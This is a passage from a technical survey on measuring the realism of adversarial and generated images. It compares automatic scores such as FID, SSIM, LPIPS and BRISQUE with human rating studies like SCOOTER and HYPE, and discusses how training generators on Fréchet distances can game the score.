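Precision and recall separately measure two aspects of how well the distribution of generated images matches that of real ones. In the usual version, each real image is the centre of a ball in feature space that reaches its $k$-th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these balls. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball constructed the same way around the generated images. A collapsed GAN that makes only one convincing face would have high precision and almost no recall.

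These measures no longer separate the best generators' images from photographs either. In Yang and colleagues' tests, validation photographs had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.66, while their best generator scored 0.77 and 0.68.

For attacks, precision has a practical advantage over FID because it assesses each image individually. If ten images in 1,000 are junk, a researcher can list the images outside the balls and check whether they are the ones that fool the classifier. But the assessment is only as reliable as the features. The noise images that had nearly the same Inception features as real photographs would probably count as precise.

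### Comparing an image with its original

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends only on the mean squared difference between pixel values, MSE:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}.$$

A higher peak signal-to-noise ratio is better. Brightening every pixel by 10 steps gives 28.1 decibels, and so does randomly brightening or darkening each pixel by 10 steps, although the random change looks much worse.

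The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches. If two patches have means $\mu$ and $\mu'$, variances $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma'^2$, and covariance $\sigma_{xx'}$, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu\mu'+c_1)(2\sigma_{xx'}+c_2)}{(\mu^2+\mu'^2+c_1)(\sigma^2+\sigma'^2+c_2)},$$

averaged over the image, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants and 1 is a perfect match. For a patch with a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 10, the brightness shift leaves SSIM at about 0.997, while the random change lowers it to about 0.72.

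LPIPS compares the features $\hat f_\ell$ that a network computes at several layers, after scaling them to unit length at each position $p$:

$$\mathrm{LPIPS} = \sum_\ell \frac{1}{P_\ell}\sum_{p}\big\|w_\ell\odot\big(\hat f_\ell(x)_p-\hat f_\ell(x')_p\big)\big\|_2^2.$$

Here $P_\ell$ is the number of positions, and the weights $w_\ell$ come from training on human judgements of which of two images is closer to a third. A lower LPIPS is better. LPIPS tolerates harmless changes better than PSNR, but it relies on a neural network, so an attack might raise the score without visibly changing the image.

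All three measure closeness alone, so they would penalise a perfectly realistic new photograph of the same subject.

### Scoring a single image

NIQE and BRISQUE score an image from its local patterns of brightness and contrast, without comparing it to an original. NIQE computes the distance between the image's statistics and those of a collection of undamaged photographs, while BRISQUE predicts a quality score with a model trained on human ratings of damaged pictures. Lower scores are better for both. They measure only low-level aspects of realism. Neither recognises objects, so a sharp picture of a cat with two heads could score very well.

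Chen and colleagues, who devised the query-based diffusion attack, reported these measures for adversarial images. The table compares them with FID. SignHunter, a variant of the attack, estimates only the sign of each gradient entry.

| Attack | FID | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | NIQE | BRISQUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | – | – | – | 5.64 | 17.58 |
| Query-based, 720 queries | 59.6 | 23.28 | 0.685 | 0.107 | 5.20 | 16.97 |
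| Query-based, SignHunter | 62.4 | 22.33 | 0.679 | 0.148 | 5.56 | 14.90 |
| DiffAttack | 65.4 | 22.51 | 0.664 | 0.143 | 5.83 | 18.00 |
| APA-GC | 72.0 | 21.09 | 0.667 | 0.220 | 5.50 | 24.40 |
| ACA | 64.8 | 17.96 | 0.565 | 0.386 | 7.52 | 26.47 |
| NatADiff | 66.1 | 9.06 | 0.179 | 0.738 | 6.74 | 18.06 |

ACA has a much better FID than APA-GC, but worse scores on every other measure. This is consistent with an attack that redraws much of each scene with plausible new content. NatADiff has by far the worst PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS because it makes new pictures, but its BRISQUE is close to that of clean photographs.

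The single-image scores are harder to trust. Both versions of the query-based attack score better than clean photographs on NIQE and BRISQUE. The attack is unlikely to have made the photographs more natural, but denoising may have removed some grain or compression damage, which would improve these scores. The two measures also give conflicting results for APA-GC, which scores better than the clean photographs on NIQE but much worse on BRISQUE.

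Chen and colleagues collected no human ratings, so the table shows where the measures disagree but not which is right. By all three measures of closeness, though, the query-based attack without guidance stays closer to its originals than the other attacks listed.

### Finding where an adversarial set differs

A single score can't show what changed, but the October 2026 directional decomposition by Lee and Kim, which linked FID's rise on COCO to simpler compositions, can. The best pairing of the two Gaussians moves each reference point $x$ to $m + A(x-m_r)$, where the matrix $A$ reshapes the reference covariance $C_r$ into that of the other set. A direction $w$ then contributes $w^\top M w$ to the distance, with

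$$M = \delta\delta^\top + (I-A)\,C_r\,(I-A), \qquad \delta = m_r - m.$$

The first term comes from the shift in the mean, and the second from changes in spread and correlation. The eigenvectors of $M$ with the largest eigenvalues are the directions that contribute most.

A feature can contribute a lot to the distance even when its own distribution is the same in both sets. In the earlier example, where the sets differ only in the correlation between two features, each feature contributes half of the total distance of 0.8.

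To name the directions, Lee and Kim used 24 visual concepts, such as brightness. For each concept, they used CLIP to select the 10% of reference images that fitted it best and the 10% that fitted it worst. They defined the concept's direction as the difference between the two groups' average Inception features. They took a second list of directions from the weights Inception uses to score each class.

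Lee and Kim applied the method to images, videos and proteins, not to adversarial images, but it could also help in studying attacks. If the main directions match Inception's class weights but none of the visual concepts, the attack has probably raised FID by fooling Inception. The method could also separate the effects of an attack from those of the autoencoder it uses. In their video experiment, they found one group of directions by applying a fixed distortion and another by making the distortion flicker. Attack researchers could similarly compare the originals with copies that have only passed through the autoencoder, and then compare those copies with the attacked images.

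The method needs a reference covariance of full rank, so with Inception features the reference set must have more than 2,048 images. The attacked set can be smaller, though its statistics would then be noisy. For edited photographs, the true pairs are known, so researchers can more simply average the squared change in features from each original to its attacked version. This average is never smaller than the Fréchet distance, and it would reveal an attack that swapped the features of cats and dogs while leaving FID at zero.

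The choice of reference set also affects FID. Lee and Kim compared Stable Diffusion images with six reference sets and found that extra denoising steps moved the average features in similar directions for all six. But FID rose against COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet, fell against two sets of faces, and hardly changed against a set of aesthetically pleasing images. An attack that moved the features in one direction could therefore improve or worsen FID, depending on the reference set.

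### Training directly on a Fréchet distance

Since the Fréchet distance has a gradient, researchers can train a generator to lower it. But a reliable estimate takes about 50,000 images, and a training batch has about 1,000. Yang and colleagues solved this with running averages. At each step, the new mean is 99.9% of the old running mean plus 0.1% of the current batch's mean, and the products of features needed for the covariance are averaged the same way. The loss uses these running statistics, but the gradient passes only through the current batch.

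The running averages are essential. Training on Inception features cut pMF-B's FID to 0.81 with them, but raised it to 3.84 with the batch alone. The method can also make a slow generator fast. JiT-L normally takes 50 denoising steps and has an FID of 2.59. With a single step, its FID was 291.6 before training and 0.77 after. When generators were trained with a loss that combined Inception, SigLIP and MAE features, people preferred their images to those of the original generators in all three families tested.

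The images did improve, but their FID was no longer independent evidence of it. A score is informative when a generator can lower it only by making better images. Once the score is used as the loss, training also produces changes that lower it without improving the images, or while making them worse. In a stress test, Yang and colleagues trained pMF-B to get good Inception-based scores, using 100 times the usual learning rate. Its Inception Score reached 660, compared with 232 for real photographs, and its FID improved to 2.09. But the pictures had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours, and the six-network ratio rose from 13.7 to 50.7.

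The same thing happens in ordinary training, where Gao and colleagues call it Fréchet hacking. When the generator JiT-B was trained on Inception features, its Inception ratio fell by 29.4% between steps 50,000 and 75,000, while its CLIP ratio rose by 8.5%.

This applies equally to an attack generator trained with FID, LPIPS or any other measure in its loss, and to a lesser extent to researchers who choose an attack's settings by its score. Both cases need a measure that was not used to train the generator or choose the settings. Gao and colleagues used the average ratio for ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP to check generators trained on Inception, SigLIP and MAE. The best generator from Yang and colleagues scores 2.69 on these three networks, compared with 1.89 when the average includes the networks used to train it.

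Even a held-out network may not be fully independent of the one used in training. CLIP and SigLIP both learned from images and text. Training pMF-B on SigLIP features alone cut its CLIP ratio from 23.3 to 10.8, whereas training on Inception features cut it only to 21.1. The drop with SigLIP may come partly from better images and partly from blind spots that the two networks share.

Gao and colleagues tried to reduce the hacking by adding a feature network that keeps training to find differences between real and generated images, much like a GAN's discriminator. For JiT-L, this lowered the held-out average from 5.46 to 3.20. The generated images were still more than three times as far from the training set as real photographs were, even though their FID was 0.73.

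## What human observers see

Researchers use automatic scores in place of human judgements because they cost less, so one way to check the scores is to ask people. But whether people judge the same images to be natural can depend on what they are asked and how long they look.

### Three kinds of question and their chance levels

In a labelling task, people choose the class that an image shows, which tests label validity. With $k$ classes, guessing is right $1/k$ of the time. That is 50% with two classes, 10% with ten, and 6.25% with the 16 classes in *LAION-C* (2025), a test on distorted images. If people recognise a share $p$ of the images and guess on the rest, their accuracy is

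$$p + \frac{1-p}{k}.$$

If people guess at random when they don't recognise an image, an accuracy of 55% means that they recognised half of the images if there were ten classes, but only a tenth if there were two. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) adds a "cannot tell" option for images people don't recognise. Only five people have tried this version so far.

In a paired comparison, people see two images and pick the real one, or the altered one. Guessing is right 50% of the time. If the pair is an original and its altered copy, people can look for differences, so the task tests how close the copy is to the original as well as how real it looks. If the two images are unrelated, the task tests only how real the altered one looks.

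People can also judge one image at a time. *HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) showed each person 50 real and 50 generated images and measured the share of wrong answers. Guessing again gives 50% wrong answers, but only if the test includes real images. People could hardly tell StyleGAN's small images of celebrity faces from real ones, since they called 62.2% of the generated faces and 60.7% of the real faces real.

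A rating scale has no fixed chance level. If adversarial images are indistinguishable from photographs, they should get the same average rating as photographs in the same session.

### Different verdicts on the same images

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, changed pixels by up to 32 brightness steps to fool ten networks at once. They chose a change that was large enough to notice but that they judged too small to affect how someone with unlimited time would label the image. Viewers with unlimited time should therefore label the altered images correctly, but also be able to tell them from the originals when comparing the two.

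They then showed 38 people each image for about 63 milliseconds and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. People made more mistakes on the adversarial images than on clean images or images with the same perturbation turned upside down, so the extra noise alone doesn't explain the effect. In another test, neither answer was correct. For example, people had to choose "cat" or "dog" for an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". They picked the attack's target more than half the time in this test.

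The wording of the question put to human raters also matters. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) notes that attacks that swap words for synonyms do well when people rate how similar two sentences are. Sentences that share most of their words seem similar even if their meanings differ. Asking people whether the meaning has changed is a stricter test.

### How SCOOTER tests an attack

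Fazlija and colleagues developed SCOOTER because they found few convincing human studies of unrestricted attacks. Of the 16 attack papers they classify, three didn't check image quality, six used only automatic measures, and seven asked people. They consider all seven human studies inadequate because such studies typically leave out steps like calculating the sample size in advance or checking that participants pay attention.

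Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues (2024), in *How Real Is Real?*, originally proposed a 13-minute test in which people would rate images on a slider from −100 to +100. They planned to recruit 690 people for each of three attacks and use the results to determine how many were needed. The 2025 study used a five-point scale, took about 18 minutes, and settled on 50 people per attack.

Fazlija and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, an online service, and accepted only people who reported fluent English and normal colour vision. Participants then had to pass a colour test and pick out the edited image in at least five of six pairs. Someone guessing would pass the second check about 11% of the time.

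In the main task, each person rated 50 photographs, 50 adversarial images and six attention checks, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The attention checks were badly damaged pictures or pictures with written instructions, and anyone who failed two was excluded. For the first attack, 74 of the 128 people invited gave usable ratings.

An ordinary significance test wouldn't suit this study, because a small or careless study can easily fail to find a difference that exists. SCOOTER therefore uses an equivalence test, which assumes that the two average ratings differ by more than 0.2 and asks whether the data rule this out. An attack passes only if the test rejects both possibilities:

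$$\mu_{\text{real}} - \mu_{\text{adv}} > 0.2 \quad\text{and}\quad \mu_{\text{real}} - \mu_{\text{adv}} < -0.2.$$

The sample size and the margin of 0.2 come from 50 million simulated studies for each of the first three attacks. Each simulation drew 50 people from the 61 or 74 who had taken part, and the average rating for photographs never moved by more than 0.2. These samples overlap heavily, so averages from 50 new people would vary roughly twice as much, which is still small compared with the differences the study found. A bigger weakness is that the margin reflects random variation in the ratings, and nobody has shown that people start to notice a change at 0.2.

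### Every attack failed

The study tested attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 classifier, using 2,966 ImageNet photographs. SemAdv shifts an image's hue and saturation, while cAdv and NCF recolour parts of it. DiffAttack (2023), ACA and AdvPP (by Zhang and colleagues) use diffusion models. A later experiment added GA-DMI-FSA, an unrestricted attack related to the method that won the 2021 competition.

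The table shows average ratings from people and from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images. The last column gives the Fréchet distance between the adversarial images and the photographs, computed on DINOv2 features. Lower is supposedly better.

| Attack | Attack success rate | Adversarial images | Photographs | Gap | GPT-4o, adversarial images | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
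| GA-DMI-FSA | 3.6% | −0.52 | 0.49 | 1.01 | – | – |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 0.50 | 1,865 |
| SemAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | −0.91 | 1,329 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | −0.63 | 793 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | −1.51 | 696 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | −1.41 | 548 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | −1.50 | 147 |

Even the smallest gap is five times the margin. Failing an equivalence test doesn't by itself prove that people can see a difference, but the p-values for a gap above 0.2 were almost exactly 1, so a test in the opposite direction would have been highly significant.

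Some attacks also made people doubt the real photographs. In the AdvPP and ACA sessions, photographs got lower ratings than in the other four main experiments, and people spent about eight seconds on each image instead of six. The gap between the ratings of photographs and adversarial images is therefore a better way to compare attacks than the adversarial rating alone, and it puts ACA slightly ahead of SemAdv.

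These results are less favorable than those in the papers that introduced the attacks. Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, concluded from user studies that cAdv's images look photorealistic compared with those from other attacks. Zhang and colleagues describe AdvPP's changes as difficult for people to notice. One likely reason for the difference is that SCOOTER uses a robust classifier, which forces attacks to make larger changes. In the small Latent Transfer Attack study, which used ordinary classifiers, DiffAttack's images passed as unmodified more than half the time.

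SCOOTER also didn't ask people to label the images, although its definition of an unrestricted adversarial image requires the label to stay the same. This matters most for ACA, whose images only vaguely resemble the originals and often show the main object abstractly. Some of them may no longer show the original class.

### Do automatic ratings agree with people?

GPT-4o correctly rated 95.8% of the photographs as real. It gave negative ratings to 89% to 95% of the images from SemAdv, cAdv, NCF and DiffAttack, but to only 61.4% of ACA's and 29.5% of AdvPP's. On average it rated AdvPP's images as real, while people didn't. The model is therefore useful for rejecting a bad attack cheaply, at under $5 for the whole set of photographs, but an attack that it misses may still be obvious to people. Newer models may do better.

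SCOOTER computed a Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features instead of FID. This distance ranks the six attacks in exactly the opposite order to people's ratings of the adversarial images. NCF has by far the best distance and the worst rating, while AdvPP has the worst distance and the best rating.

Differences in the number of images may explain much of this mismatch between Fréchet distances and people's ratings. The distances cover only successful attacks, about 2,700 images for NCF and 240 for AdvPP. Small sets inflate the distance, and the attacks that people rated highest tended to succeed least often. A kernel distance on the same features, which can avoid this bias, gives the best scores to SemAdv and AdvPP, the two attacks people rated highest of the six. It still ranks NCF above ACA and DiffAttack, so it doesn't match people's ratings well either.

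Measures that compare each image with its original did little better. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 of them, and TOPIQ agreed with people most consistently. Its rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.46 for SemAdv's images, 0.27 for DiffAttack's and between −0.06 and 0.14 for the rest. Noisy ratings may explain some of the low values, since NCF's images had fewer than two ratings each on average. But AdvPP's images had about ten each, and TOPIQ's correlation for them was still only 0.10.

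Studies of ordinary generated images have tested FID against human judgments. Lower FIDs are better, so a reliable FID should have a correlation near −1 with realism. Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of −0.03 across six sets of generated faces. Truncation made StyleGAN's large portraits fool people more often (27.6% of answers were wrong, up from 19.0%), but it worsened FID from 4.4 to 13.8.

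Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *TRIG*, asked 24 people to make 4,800 choices about which of two images had the more realistic texture. FID's correlation with the resulting ranking was +0.47, meaning it tended to give better scores to the images that people liked less. Their own measure, which uses features from a network trained on textures, had a correlation of −0.75. Applying the Fréchet formula to those texture features still gave −0.60, which suggests that the Inception features cause more of the problem than the formula does.

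### Objections to human studies

The most common objection to human studies is their cost. A SCOOTER study costs about £215 per attack, which is modest compared with the roughly 124 hours of GPU time needed to make ACA's images. Zhou and colleagues spent about $60 per generator on 30 people, and found that adding more people improved precision only slowly. However, no one can run a human study at every step of training. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* suggests training a model on human judgements and asking people only when its predictions are uncertain. One such model predicted people's realism scores with 66% accuracy, the same rate at which people agreed with each other.

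No single viewing time is right for every test, since a driver may glance at a sign while a content moderator can study a picture. Researchers can choose a time that fits the attack they are worried about, or measure how much time people need. The timed version of HYPE measures this by showing images for less time after correct answers and for more time after mistakes. People needed 363 milliseconds to recognize StyleGAN's truncated portraits as fake and 241 milliseconds for the untruncated ones. The timed and untimed versions ranked the face generators in the same order, so timing may matter less for comparing generators than for deciding whether an image could fool someone at a glance.

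Some labelling tasks also need expertise that most people lack. Few people could identify a Chesapeake Bay retriever, one of ImageNet's classes, so Elsayed and colleagues merged some of the narrow classes into six familiar ones, such as "dog". But broad classes can't be used to test whether an attack has turned one breed into another. That test requires experts or reference photographs of both breeds. Spotting edits takes less specialised skill. When Fazlija and colleagues added seven people who had got only four of the six practice pairs right, cAdv's average rating rose by just 0.02.

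Experienced crowd workers may know what to look for, and they can share tips on forums. Zhou and colleagues told everyone that half the images were fake, so that workers who had heard this elsewhere had no advantage, and recruited different people for each test. SCOOTER draws each person's images at random from a large collection, which makes memorised answers nearly useless. But its instructions describe typical signs of editing, and its advertisement reads "How good are you at detecting modified images?", which makes participants more suspicious than someone scrolling past a picture. The photographs in each session partly correct for general suspicion but not for advice that helps people spot the edits, so SCOOTER is best seen as a test against alert observers.

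Finally, some images are ambiguous before any attack. SCOOTER excludes photographs that show more than one ImageNet object, but even a single object can be ambiguous. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which each person classified 300 images that could be a duck or a rabbit. With so many answers per person, researchers can separate someone's general preference for ducks from the effect of a particular image. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), 64 people chose between two classes and rated their confidence.

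Attack studies could similarly have people label the original images first and report how the answers change. If the share of people who call an image a duck falls from 52% to 48%, the majority label changes, but people's perception hardly does. A fall from 98% to 52% leaves the majority label the same, even though the attack has made a clear image ambiguous.

### What it would take to calibrate a score

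Calibrating FID requires human ratings for many sets of images. SCOOTER has only six sets with a Fréchet distance, all made against one classifier. A better collection would include many attacks at several strengths and with different surrogates, and would have the same number of images in every set. It would also need human ratings for the unattacked baselines that an FID report should include.

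Ten attacks at three strengths would make 30 sets and cost about £6,500 at SCOOTER's rate. The automatic score could use thousands of images from each set while people rated a random 250. If 50 participants each rated 50 adversarial images, every image people rated would get ten ratings. Researchers could then split the participants into two groups and see how well the groups' averages agree, which would show how much agreement to expect from an automatic score.

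Researchers should collect labels separately from realism ratings, since FID doesn't use labels. They should also test any calibration of FID against human ratings on attacks that weren't used to fit it, because Zhou and colleagues found that FID's agreement with people differed between generators. A curve fitted to recoloured photographs might not work for images from a diffusion model.

The result would be an estimate, with a margin of error, of the rating gap at each FID score. At present, nobody knows whether people would notice the 1.8-point FID gap between images from the unguided query-based diffusion attack and clean photographs.
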